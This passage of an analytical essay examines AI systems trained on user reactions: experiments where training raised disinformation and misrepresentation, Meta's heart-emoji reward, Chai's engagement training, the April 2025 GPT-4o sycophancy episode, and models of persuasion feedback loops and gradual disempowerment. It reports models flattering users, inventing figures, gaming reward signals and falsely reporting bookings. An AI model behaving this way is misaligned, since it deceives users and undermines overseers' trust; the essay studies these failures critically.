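| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | Figures not in the source | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | Figures not in the source | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | Figures not in the source | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | Figures not in the source | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in campaign messages and encouragement of unsafe acts on social media also increased. In one sales example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In another example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote in its post that 80 people had died.

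El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which can make small changes look dramatic. The 188.6% rise in disinformation for Qwen on social media is from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The 14% rise in misrepresentation for Llama amounts to only about three sales pitches. Repeated runs of the automated judge on the original model's pitches varied by more than that, putting the rate anywhere from 1.8% to 2.5%. The abstract also pairs this 14% rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the sales gain comes from the simpler training method and the rise in misrepresentation from text feedback.

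The definition of disinformation is also narrow. The judge looked for figures that weren't in the source, so it would flag a true statistic from elsewhere and miss a false claim without numbers.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by facts such as age, education and income. The models again won more often, and misrepresentation and populist language still increased. But invented figures in election messages didn't increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. With the original audience, Llama's social media posts had also won more often while containing fewer invented figures. Training on an audience's choices can therefore increase deception, but doesn't always.

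In one part of the study, real people compared 49 pairs of product descriptions. They chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, which is very close to the gain in the simulation. The statistical test treated every choice as independent, although only 38 people made them, so the result is less certain than it appears.

It also measures which description people preferred, not whether they would have bought anything. Influence would require an increase in total purchases, but the simulated customers had to buy one of the two products, so a model could win more contests without increasing that total.

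Reinforcement learning can reduce deception if the reward penalises it. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used such a reward and reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models.

### What happened when companies used real reactions

Chai Research, which runs a platform for social chatbots, provides an early public example. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model on people's interactions with its chatbots and used it to reject low-scoring draft replies. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and increased the share of users who kept coming back by more than 30%.

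Those results show that reactions from real users can teach a system to hold people's attention, but not whether the longer conversations were good for anyone. In 2023, Vice reported that a man had died by suicide after talking to one of the company's chatbots. Williams and colleagues note that the chatbot's published replies resemble those of their own trained models. They suggest that engagement training could have contributed, but they have no evidence that it did.

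*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta that used the heart emojis people can add to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. People gave a heart to only about one reply in 1,000, so the team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would receive one. They then trained three versions of a large Llama model. All three were rewarded for helpfulness (with a weight of 0.7) and safety (0.3), but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

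Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The version with the middle level of reward for hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the version with no such reward, and the version with the strongest reward received 28% more. If the version with no reward received one heart per 1,000 replies, the 28% increase means about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies.

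Most visibly, the chatbot became more cheerful. When the training put too much emphasis on heart reactions, the model also learned to add lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly. Goodhart's law applies here as it did to accepted code, because a farewell could attract a heart without making the answer any better.

Both versions trained for hearts received more of them but scored worse on Meta's internal measures of helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell further in the version with the stronger reward. The paper's introduction describes helpfulness and safety as maintained, which is hard to reconcile with these scores. The conflict between hearts and these measures comes partly from refusals. Users seldom give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request, so the reward model gave low scores even to appropriate refusals.

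The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with engagement. Among new users, a share of hearts 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation may exist because people who already liked the chatbot were more likely both to send hearts and to return. But the team's choice shows how a company can select a measure of approval because it predicts continued use.

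The reward model also predicted average reactions very well. Meta used it to score ten versions of the chatbot that it hadn't trained for hearts, using a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in how often users sent hearts. Meta could therefore estimate whether users would react more warmly to a new version before releasing it. Predicting an average over many people is much easier than predicting what one person will do, but it is enough for choosing between versions.

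### Why code suggestions are different

Cursor's Tab feature also learns from users' real reactions. Jain reported that the model began withholding suggestions more often, but there was no sign that it had learned to pressure or mislead programmers.

Two features of the product may explain the difference. Programmers can read the suggested code before they accept it, whereas the simulated customers in the booking experiment couldn't see that their reservation had failed. The penalty for rejected suggestions also discourages the model from making suggestions that are likely to be rejected. Programmers can still accept code with a fault that shows up weeks later, and a reward based on the keypress wouldn't reflect that fault.

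Cursor's Composer model learned to issue invalid commands by exploiting the way the company processed its data, not a weakness in the programmers using it. Training on users' reactions is probably safest when users can check what they are reacting to and quickly find out if they were wrong. They can rarely do either with personal advice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure came after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

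OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the sycophancy.

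This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It didn't publish a comparison of versions with and without the thumbs signal. At most, its account supports the conclusion that user ratings were probably one of several causes.

OpenAI's account is clearer about why the company missed the problem. The new model did well in automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it.

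That trial measured thumbs ratings, people's preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they used the product. A model that has learned to win thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on such a test, whether or not it has become more helpful. The trial could show that people liked the update, but not that they liked it for the wrong reasons. The booking experiment had the same weakness, because users were pleased to hear about reservations that didn't exist.

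Real users, however, were harder to fool than the simulated ones. OpenAI says user feedback helped alert it to the problem within days of the release, so some people evidently disliked the flattery once they had seen enough of it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

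The changes at Meta and OpenAI were milder than the worst behaviour in the simulations. Their models became more cheerful or agreeable with people in general, and neither company reported that its model had learned to pick out vulnerable users. But OpenAI's trial relied on aggregate figures, which would barely change if a model mistreated only one user in 50.

### What is known about current practice

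In response, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a release over behaviour problems even if users seem to like the model. It didn't promise to stop training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it described as often useful. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so ratings from even a small share of them would supply a great deal of training data.

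It is unclear from these accounts how much weight OpenAI now gives to users' ratings, and whether it also trains on what people do after they receive an answer. The company has said that it tracks whether people return to ChatGPT, but it may use this measure only to judge the product, not as a reward in training. Cursor and Meta have published more about the rewards they used.

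## Does the feedback loop between adoption, prediction and persuasion compound?

The loop compounds if each increase in users leads to another at least as large. If each increase is smaller than the last, growth still brings some further growth, but the additions soon shrink to almost nothing. Evidence for each link separately can't show which happens, because the outcome depends on the product of the links' strengths.

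### A simple model

The model below is an illustration, and nobody has measured its three numbers for a real product. Suppose that:

- a 1% rise in users cuts prediction error by α%
- a 1% cut in prediction error raises compliance by β%
- a 1% rise in compliance raises the number of users by γ%

The loop gain, *G*, is the percentage of further user growth that a 1% rise in users causes after one pass round the loop:

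*G* = αβγ

Take α = 0.2, β = 0.5 and γ = 1.5, and suppose an advertising campaign brings in 1% more users. Prediction error falls by 0.2%, compliance rises by 0.1%, and the number of users rises by a further 0.15%. Those extra users start a second pass, which adds about 0.02%, and later passes add almost nothing. The total rise is

1 + *G* + *G*² + … = 1/(1 − *G*) = 1/0.85 ≈ 1.18%

| Loop gain | What an outside rise of 1% becomes |
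|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.18% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 10% |
| 1 or more | Growth feeds itself until the gain falls below 1 |

If α is 0.2, growth is self-feeding only if βγ is at least 5. This would be the case if, for example, a 1% cut in error raised compliance by 2%, and a 1% rise in compliance brought in 2.5% more users.

The total is very sensitive to the gain when the gain is close to 1, and small errors in the three numbers multiply. If someone estimates a gain of 0.5 but each number is really 30% higher, the true gain is about 1.1. A loop that seems only to double outside growth might actually keep growing without it.

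All three numbers tend to fall as a product grows. The exponent of a learning curve applies only to the reducible error, while α covers the whole error, including the floor. For the invented system that started with an error of 30% and a floor of 20 points, an exponent of 0.28 gives an α of 0.09. With 1,000 times as many users, α falls to 0.02. Compliance can't rise above 100%, which limits β, and the number of people in the world limits γ. A gain above 1 therefore can't last, though it could last long enough to make one company very large.

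The model also leaves out time. At a gain of 1.1, each pass adds 10% more than the one before, so the additions double after about seven passes. The slowest step in the loop limits how quickly those passes happen. Cursor can release a version of Tab and collect data on it within two hours, but people may take months to adopt a product or give it up.

### What would the numbers have to be?

The values of α and β depend on how the developer measures prediction error, but their product doesn't. The product is the percentage by which a 1% rise in users increases compliance, and a developer could measure it without measuring prediction error.

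The Chinese search trial comes closest to such a measurement. Clicks on search suggestions, a form of compliance, fell by 4.6% when the search engine lost the market leader's data. The table shows what this drop would imply if the engine lost different shares of its useful data, assuming that data is proportional to users.

| Share of data lost (assumed) | αβ | γ needed for self-feeding growth |
|---|---|---|
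| 10% | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 0.07 | 15 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 49 |

If the engine lost half its data or more, a 1% rise in compliance would have to bring in at least 15% more users, which is hard to believe. The calculation applies to search suggestions, not to personal advice, where the learning curve may still be steep.

Steering would strengthen the loop. Suppose a 1% rise in compliance also cuts prediction error by δ%, because people who follow suggestions become more predictable. The gain is then

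*G* = αβγ / (1 − βδ)

With the original numbers, *G* rises from 0.15 to only 0.17 if δ is 0.2, but doubles to 0.30 if δ is 1. Nobody has measured δ either, and there is little evidence that real recommenders make people more predictable.

### When compliance drives people away

If a million people join a service each month and 10% of its users leave, the number of users settles at 10 million, when as many people leave as join. If better suggestions cut monthly departures to 9%, it settles at 11.1 million. If people feel pressured and 12% leave, it settles at 8.3 million.

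In that last case, γ is negative, so the loop works against growth. With α and β as before and a γ of −1.5, *G* is −0.15, and a 1% rise in users from outside the loop shrinks to 0.87%.

Better suggestions and pressure can both raise compliance at the same time, so a single γ averages two different effects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1% rise in compliance brings in 1.5% more users when it comes from better suggestions and loses 2% of users when it comes from pressure. If pressure accounts for a share *s* of the rise, γ is 1.5 − 3.5*s*, which turns negative once *s* passes 43%. A developer could therefore see compliance and users rise together for some time while using more and more pressure.

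Distrust can slow the loop before anyone feels pressured. Burtell and Woodside point out that people often distrust new technologies, especially when they don't trust the company or government that controls them. They also acknowledge that people may instead trust machines more than they trust other people.

User resistance limits only the pressure that people notice. ChatGPT users soon objected to GPT-4o's flattery, but participants in Sabour and colleagues' experiment still rated advisers with hidden objectives as helpful. If a company drops whatever makes people leave, it will remove clumsy pressure first and leave the kind that users can't detect.

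### Data that builds up without new users

A product with a constant number of users still collects data every day, so its predictions can improve for years without new users. Someone who sees prediction accuracy and user numbers rise together may wrongly conclude that each is driving the other.

How far the improvement goes depends on how quickly old data loses its value. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, work this out for a company that forecasts something that keeps changing, such as demand. They call the company's accuracy its stock of knowledge, Ω, defined as 1 divided by the average squared error of its forecast. If no new data arrives, the share of this stock that the company loses in each period is

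1 − 1/(ρ² + σ²Ω)

Here σ² is the size of the random changes in each period, and ρ measures how strongly one period's value carries over to the next. The company loses knowledge faster when the world changes more. It also loses a larger share of its knowledge when it knows more, because the next random change worsens a precise forecast more than a vague one.

The next table applies the formula to an invented product that starts with no knowledge and whose users supply one unit of data a month, with σ² = 0.01 and ρ = 1.

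| Month | Stock of knowledge | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 10.1 | 0.10 |
| Eventually | 10.5 | 0.095 |

The error falls by almost 90% in ten months, although no new users have joined. It then levels off because the company loses about as much knowledge each month as it gains. Doubling the number of users would raise the final stock of knowledge by only 44%, from 10.5 to 15.2, because a larger stock also decays faster.

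Accountants write off purchased data like software, at about 30% a year, but Farboodi and Veldkamp argue that the rate at which data actually loses value varies widely. Records of where people live or what they like should stay useful for longer than records of share trading. For an AI adviser, knowledge of how people generally respond to arguments may stay useful for years, while knowledge of one user's current worries may stay useful for a week.

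### Growth speeds up, then slows down

Farboodi and Veldkamp also model a feedback loop in which better forecasts let a company make better products, which leads to more sales, and each sale generates more data. In their model, a single new company entering a market of established ones can follow an S-shaped path. It grows slowly while it has little data, speeds up as the loop strengthens, then slows as extra data becomes less useful.

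The slow start can become a trap, because a company with little data makes poor products, sells few of them and so collects little data. To escape, it may have to buy data or sell at a loss to gather it. Farboodi and Veldkamp compare this to Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it became profitable. They also treat free apps as a form of barter, in which people give data in exchange for the app.

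The acceleration happens only if, among other things, the company can put new data to use cheaply and its products sell for a high enough price. Under other conditions, returns diminish from the start.

In the basic model, the returns to data always diminish in the long run, because a forecast can't be better than perfect and some events can't be forecast from any data. Farboodi and Veldkamp identify one exception: data can sustain growth if a company uses it for research that permanently improves its technology. An AI company might do this if its users' conversations helped it discover better training methods, rather than make better predictions about those users.

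If AI products follow the same pattern, the loop should be strongest for products that are still short of data. As with search, a chatbot with a billion users probably has enough data for common requests but perhaps not for rare ones.

The model assumes that data makes products better, so customers have a good reason to buy more. That may not hold for the loop in this chapter, because a system trained for compliance might use data to push people harder without giving them a reason to return. Farboodi and Veldkamp also consider marketing that takes customers from rivals. In the extreme case, the losses to other companies cancel out all the gains from data, and companies still collect too much of it. Similarly, an AI adviser that becomes more persuasive could take influence from its competitors without raising the total influence of AI on the public.

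### Why data is usually a weaker advantage than a network

Hagiu and Wright argue in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* that people usually greatly overestimate how well data protects a market leader. Some executives and investors expect data to give the same protection as a network effect, in which a service such as a telephone network becomes more valuable to each customer as more people join.

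A feedback loop based on data has more steps than an ordinary network effect. In Hagiu's 2024 slides, *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, more customers directly make a product more valuable to each of them in an ordinary network effect. With data, the company has to learn something from its customers, use it to improve the product, and attract more use as a result, and any of these steps can fail. Someone who leaves a search engine loses only the difference in quality between the old engine and the new one, whereas someone who leaves a messaging service also loses contact with the people who stay.

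Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, examine mathematically how learning from customers affects competition. In a 2020 working version of the paper, Hagiu and Wright set out a contest between an established company and a newcomer. All customers buy from whichever company offers the better deal, and that company learns from them. The value of its product is

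*s* + *f*(*N*)

where *s* is the value without any learning, *N* is the number of periods in which the company has had customers, and *f*(*N*) is the value it has added by learning from them. At some point, *f* stops rising, because the company has learned all it can.

With across-user learning, a company that wins customers in one period keeps winning them, because its product improves while its rival's doesn't. But a newcomer with a better algorithm can overtake a leader that started with far more data, if the newcomer's product will eventually be better. The newcomer may have more left to learn, which makes it worthwhile to attract customers with a very low price.

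Within-user learning makes a product more useful to existing customers, who would lose that benefit if they switched, but it does nothing to attract new ones. It could also weaken user resistance. Someone whose assistant has learned about them for two years may put up with some pressure rather than start again elsewhere.

The two kinds of learning together can create a network effect. If people know that switching will be hard later, they want to choose the product that others will choose, because it will keep improving. Hagiu and Wright suggest that Google probably benefits from this in search, even though anyone can switch to Bing for free. A chatbot that remembers each user and learns from all of them combines both kinds of learning.

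In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright list conditions that determine how much protection data provides. The last column applies these conditions to AI advice and is an inference, not part of their article.

| Condition | Hagiu and Wright's example | AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Data adds much of the product's value | It does for TikTok, but buyers of smart TVs care more about the picture | Partly, since much of a chatbot's ability comes from general text |
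| Learning continues as data grows | A smart thermostat soon learns all it needs | Probably for unusual problems, less so for common ones |
| Rivals can't copy what the company learns | They can copy visible software features, but not how a company runs its call centre | They can copy the instruction to use facts, but not a private reward model |
| Rivals can't find similar data | Makers of spam filters can buy it cheaply | Text is plentiful, but records of how people respond to suggestions are scarce |
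| One user's data helps others | It mostly doesn't for thermostats | It can, especially for people with similar problems |

The scarcity of response data could matter a great deal. Hagiu and Wright quote the founder of x.ai, a company whose software arranged meetings by email. Asked whether Google's enormous archive was a threat, he said it contained no examples of people negotiating with a software agent. To get them, Google would have had to launch such an agent and see how people reacted. Similarly, to get data on influence, a company would have to deploy a system that tries to influence people and record how they respond.

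Hagiu and Wright conclude in a second article, *Data-enabled learning*, that network effects based on data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to lock customers in. Radsch's *Layered Data Layered Power* (2026) puts more weight on who controls the flow of future data than on who owns the largest archive. Using Google's illegal search monopoly as a case study, Radsch argues that this control raises barriers to entry, and that regulators miss the harm when they examine one market at a time.

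Radsch's argument exposes a gap in the loop-gain model, which assumes that a company attracts users by raising compliance. A company whose assistant comes preinstalled on a phone gets users and their data anyway. It could dominate the market even if its γ were zero, but persuasion wouldn't be driving its growth.

Evidence that could settle the dispute is scarce. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which argues against treating data as a barrier to competition, says there are few economic studies of data network effects. The search-engine experiments are among the exceptions. They measure how data affects quality, but not whether better quality attracts enough users to continue the loop.

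### How much of ChatGPT's growth could the loop explain?

In its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. In April 2025, it had reported 500 million weekly users for ChatGPT. If both figures count the same thing, the number of users grew 2.4-fold in about 17 months.

We can't infer the loop gain from the total, because different combinations of loop gain and growth from other causes produce the same total. If the loop has had time to take full effect, growth from other causes must have been 2.4 to the power of (1 − *G*).

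| Loop gain | Growth from other causes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4-fold |
| 0.15 | 2.1-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.55-fold |
| 0.9 | 1.09-fold |

If the gain is 0.15, ChatGPT would have reached about 1.05 billion users without the loop, and the loop would account for the other 150 million. If the gain is 0.9, the loop would account for almost all of the growth. The user numbers fit every row equally well.

There are other plausible causes. OpenAI released more capable models during this period, and people may have joined because friends or employers recommended ChatGPT. User data may have helped improve the models, but bigger training runs and better research would have improved them too.

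OpenAI added thumbs ratings to ChatGPT's reward signals in April 2025, too late to explain how ChatGPT reached its first 500 million weekly users. The company may have learned from its users in other ways, though.

The number of users also can't keep growing indefinitely. The world has about 8 billion people, so 1.2 billion users can't double three times. Once that growth ends, the loop could only lead people to consult the system more often or about more things.

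The number of users measures an AI system's reach, not its influence. Someone who asks ChatGPT each week to correct an email counts the same as someone who asks it whether to leave their husband. The growth in users does show that an AI system can reach a large share of humanity, which earlier writers on persuasion could only imagine.

### How far could AI influence a whole society?

In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Kokotajlo described a version of the feedback loop in which the users are followers of an ideology. A larger movement has more money and data to build persuasion tools, the tools improve with use, and they help the movement recruit. He thought this could leave the world with fewer and more powerful ideologies.

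He predicted only a moderate decline in how well societies reason together, because he expected gradual progress and better defences. He didn't rule out something more extreme, and he argued that even a moderate decline would matter because it would make other dangers harder to notice and solve.

The loop-gain model supports one of his arguments, that small improvements can have large effects. Suppose each follower of a movement recruits 0.95 others on average. Each initial follower then leads to a total of about 20 followers, including themselves, before the movement dies out. If a persuasion tool makes recruitment 10% more effective, each follower recruits 1.045 others and the movement keeps growing until it runs out of people to convince. The same tool would make little difference to a movement whose followers each recruit only 0.2 others. Small gains in persuasive power therefore matter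 most for ideas that are already close to spreading on their own.

Simon doubts that persuasive ability will translate so readily into influence. He thinks getting people's attention is harder than producing persuasive arguments, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and about $100 with traditional campaigning. AI can produce arguments for almost nothing, but it reduces the total cost by only about 25–50%, because a campaign still has to find people willing to listen.

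The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it is unclear how many people would choose to have long, detailed conversations with a persuasive AI without being paid.

These objections apply more to political campaigns than to AI advisers. A campaign has to interrupt people who would rather do something else, while an assistant's users come to it with questions, many of them because they haven't yet made up their minds. An assistant with a billion weekly users has already overcome much of the attention problem, at least on the subjects people bring to it. If it started to promote a political party to someone who wanted a recipe, it would face Simon's obstacles again and would probably lose users.

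Burtell and Woodside warn that if machines hold most of society's persuasive power, people's beliefs could become highly correlated with those of the machines, and so depend on the few people who run the machines. A system could also persuade millions directly, without waiting for an idea to spread from person to person. They worried about systems more persuasive than 99% of humans, and AI has since outperformed elite debaters in text conversations.

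Their argument doesn't require the loop to compound. When thousands of human advisers make different mistakes, many of the mistakes cancel out across a population. But if everyone consults the same system, its mistakes push people in the same direction, so even a small effect on each person could change what a society believes. The effects of a single conversation fade, but a widely used assistant would talk to the same people again every week.

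Competition partly protects against this. Kokotajlo accepted that if every ideology had equally good tools, the balance between them might not change, but he expected the tools to be unevenly distributed. Competing assistants that make different mistakes would also restore some of the variety that Burtell and Woodside fear losing. Competition would protect less if companies trained their systems on similar data and rewarded them for similar reactions.

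*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and pass on ideas. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less need to serve human interests. The paper sees competition as part of the problem, because companies and governments that hold back from replacing people with AI will lose ground to those that don't. The shift could therefore happen without any sudden advance in AI or any plan to seize power.

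Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful ideas have always spread through culture, but the worst ones tended to weaken the communities that adopted them, which limited the damage. AI systems that create and spread ideas could remove that limit. They could also test ideas on people much faster than societies learn to resist them. The researchers call this resistance "cultural antibodies" and note that people took decades to understand the risks of spam, online radicalisation and social media algorithms.

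This challenges Kokotajlo's expectation that defences will improve, since they might improve and still fall behind. The quick response to GPT-4o's flattery is a counterexample, but that case was easy because anyone could see the flattery in the replies. A slight slant in the advice given to millions of people might be visible only in statistics that the company alone can collect.

*Gradual Disempowerment* also describes a reason to adopt AI that doesn't depend on its persuasiveness. As more of culture and social life passes through AI systems, people who refuse to use them will miss out, and some activities may eventually require an AI intermediary, as court cases usually require a lawyer. This ordinary network effect would be stronger than the kind based on data. It could keep people using a system even after they noticed it was pressuring them, which would weaken the main check on the loop.

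Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of human influence in the economy, culture and politics would reinforce one another. The same test applies to this larger feedback loop. Companies that gain wealth from AI may use some of it to shape public opinion and policy, and favourable policies may bring them more wealth, but each step passes on only part of the effect of the one before. The paper explains why the links might exist but doesn't estimate their strength, so it doesn't show that the process would run away. Even with a gain below 1, the outcome it describes could still occur, because competition between companies and between countries could keep pushing in the same direction from outside the loop.

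## When does optimising for compliance harm the user?

Training for compliance helps users when the suggested action is good for them and they wouldn't have taken it anyway. Taking prescribed medicine is a clear case. In *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) studied 60 people with type 2 diabetes. A reinforcement learning system sent 29 of them a daily text message and chose, for instance, whether to stress the benefits of the medicine or the dangers of missing it. Electronic pill bottles recorded when patients took their pills, and the system used these records to adjust its choices.

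Over six months, average adherence was 74.3% among patients who received messages and 67.7% among those who didn't. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated a gain of 13.6 percentage points. With so few patients, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 points. Because the control group received no messages, the trial can't show how much of any gain came from the learning rather than from a daily reminder.

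### A trial of learned exercise prompts

*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, with 13,463 American users of Fitbit, Google's exercise tracker, who reported walking fewer than 8,000 steps a day. For 60 days, three of the four groups received one message a day from a library of about 155. The first group got random messages, and the second got messages matched to their answers to a questionnaire about what kept them from exercising. For the third, a learning system chose the message's theme and whether to send it in the morning or the afternoon. The control group got no messages.

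The system's reward was the change in a person's steps over the next 24 hours, relative to their usual number. The researchers retrained it every week on pooled data from everyone in its group. It also used each person's recent activity. The table shows how many more steps a day its users gained than the other groups.

| Learning system compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
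| Random messages | 218 | 147 |
| Messages matched to the questionnaire | 238 | 135 |

A gain of 210 steps is about 4% of what participants walked before the trial. The evidence for this gain is weaker than the size of the trial suggests. The researchers had named four comparisons at month 2 as their main tests, and none was statistically significant. The only significant result mentioned here is the comparison with the control group, which wasn't one of the four. The analysis also covered only 7,711 of the people enrolled.

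During the first month, daily steps rose by about 390 in the control group and by about 680 in the group with the learning system. Anyone who looked only at the second group would have thought the messages' effect was more than twice as large as it was.

In both trials, doctors or researchers had decided what was good for people before the training began. The target could still be wrong for some people, such as extra steps for someone with a broken foot. But the system could choose only how to encourage an action that was good for most of its users, whereas a general adviser also chooses what to recommend.

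### When selection lowers the benefit

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows when the target fails. Suppose a message's power to win compliance is *w* + *m*, where *w* is the benefit it offers and *m* is pressure unrelated to that benefit, such as false urgency. Let σ<sub>w</sub> and σ<sub>m</sub> be their standard deviations across the messages a system could send, and ρ the correlation between them. If both follow a bell curve, then for each unit of compliance gained by selection, the average benefit changes by

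(σ<sub>w</sub>² + ρσ<sub>w</sub>σ<sub>m</sub>) / (σ<sub>w</sub>² + σ<sub>m</sub>² + 2ρσ<sub>w</sub>σ<sub>m</sub>)

The change in benefit per unit of compliance is negative when the correlation ρ is below −σ<sub>w</sub>/σ<sub>m</sub>. With σ<sub>w</sub> = 1 and σ<sub>m</sub> = 2, the threshold is −0.5. If ρ is −0.8, each unit of compliance gained reduces benefit by a third of a unit.

So pressure alone doesn't make the target harmful. At a correlation of zero, each unit of compliance still brings a fifth of a unit of benefit. Selection lowers the benefit only if less beneficial messages tend to use more pressure, and if pressure varies more between messages than benefit does. If σ<sub>m</sub> is smaller than σ<sub>w</sub>, the threshold falls below −1, the lowest possible correlation.

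Better prediction enlarges the effect on the user, whether good or bad, because the system can more reliably pick the message most likely to get compliance. Suppose it drafts 12 messages and sends the one with the highest predicted compliance. The next table uses the earlier formula for choosing the best of several drafts.

| Correlation between predicted and actual compliance | Change in benefit if ρ = 0 | Change in benefit if ρ = −0.8 |
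|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.22 | −0.22 |
| 0.6 | +0.44 | −0.44 |
| 0.9 | +0.66 | −0.66 |

The two columns mirror each other only because of the numbers chosen. Average benefit can also fall without leaving users worse off than they would be without advice. If the drafts offer 3 units of benefit on average, losing 0.66 still leaves 2.34. Users are worse off when selection picks options like suggestion B in the earlier example, which harms the many people who follow it.

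Nobody has measured ρ for a real adviser. The political persuasion experiments give mixed evidence, since facts persuaded people best but the most persuasive models were less accurate.

### Products that look better than they are

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) models when a company would use its data to promote products of little value. In the model, a platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products, each either good or bad. Buyers of a bad product normally find out after a while, but some bad products are "glossy", meaning an attractive feature or a delayed cost temporarily hides that they are bad. One of the paper's examples is mobile games that give new players early success.

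Without much data, neither the platform nor the user knows which products are glossy. With data on how similar people behaved, the platform can identify them. The user doesn't realise this, and so infers nothing from what the platform chooses to offer.

Suppose a good product is worth 1 to the user and a bad one 0. Half of all products are good, and half of the bad ones, but none of the good ones, are glossy. The user can't tell good products from bad and will pay 0.5, which is what the platform charges. Products that aren't glossy are good two times out of three, so buying one gains the user 0.17 on average. Buying a glossy one loses the user 0.5. These gains and losses cancel out on average unless the platform has data that lets it choose which kind to offer.

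The platform's choice depends on how long a product's gloss lasts. While the gloss hides bad news about the product, the user becomes more confident in it and the platform can raise the price. If the gloss fades quickly, the platform earns more by guiding people to products they will want to keep buying. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that data then benefits both the platform and its users. If the gloss lasts long enough, data increases the platform's profits and leaves users worse off. Under some further conditions, a wider range of products harms users more, because the platform is more likely to have a glossy one to offer.

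These results require unsuspecting users. If users understood what the platform knew, they could treat any surprising offer as a warning, and the platform might be unable to exploit its knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues consider unsuspecting users a realistic assumption but don't test it.

The delay before someone discovers that an AI adviser's advice was bad is the equivalent of gloss. More data is therefore more likely to help with code, which users can soon test, than with career advice.

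### People who act against their own wishes

The users in that model are misinformed. Kleinberg and colleagues show that compliance can also be misleading when users know exactly what they are getting, because people have impulses they would rather not follow. Their model concerns a feed of posts or videos. Each item is in effect a suggestion to carry on, and a user complies by viewing the next one.

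After each item, there is a chance *q* that the person still wants more. Once they have had enough, they would like to stop, but each item has a chance *p* of triggering an impulse to take another. If an item is worth *v* while they still want more, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth *k*, then an average visit gives

items = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *k*)/(1 − *q*) − *pk*/(1 − *p*)

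The table uses invented values of *v* = 2 and *k* = 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull on impulse | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Some pull | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Strong pull | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Strongest that users accept | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| More interesting, no pull | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows show visits of the same length, but the content is worth 10 to the user in one and nothing in the other. A platform that records only how long people stay can't tell which kind it is providing. If it keeps strengthening the pull, visits will lengthen steadily until people suddenly stop coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the level of pull that maximises visit length leaves users with no net benefit.

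In another version of the model, content that is harder to put down is also more valuable, and a moderate amount of it makes users better off. But if the platform maximises the length of visits, the net benefit again falls to zero.

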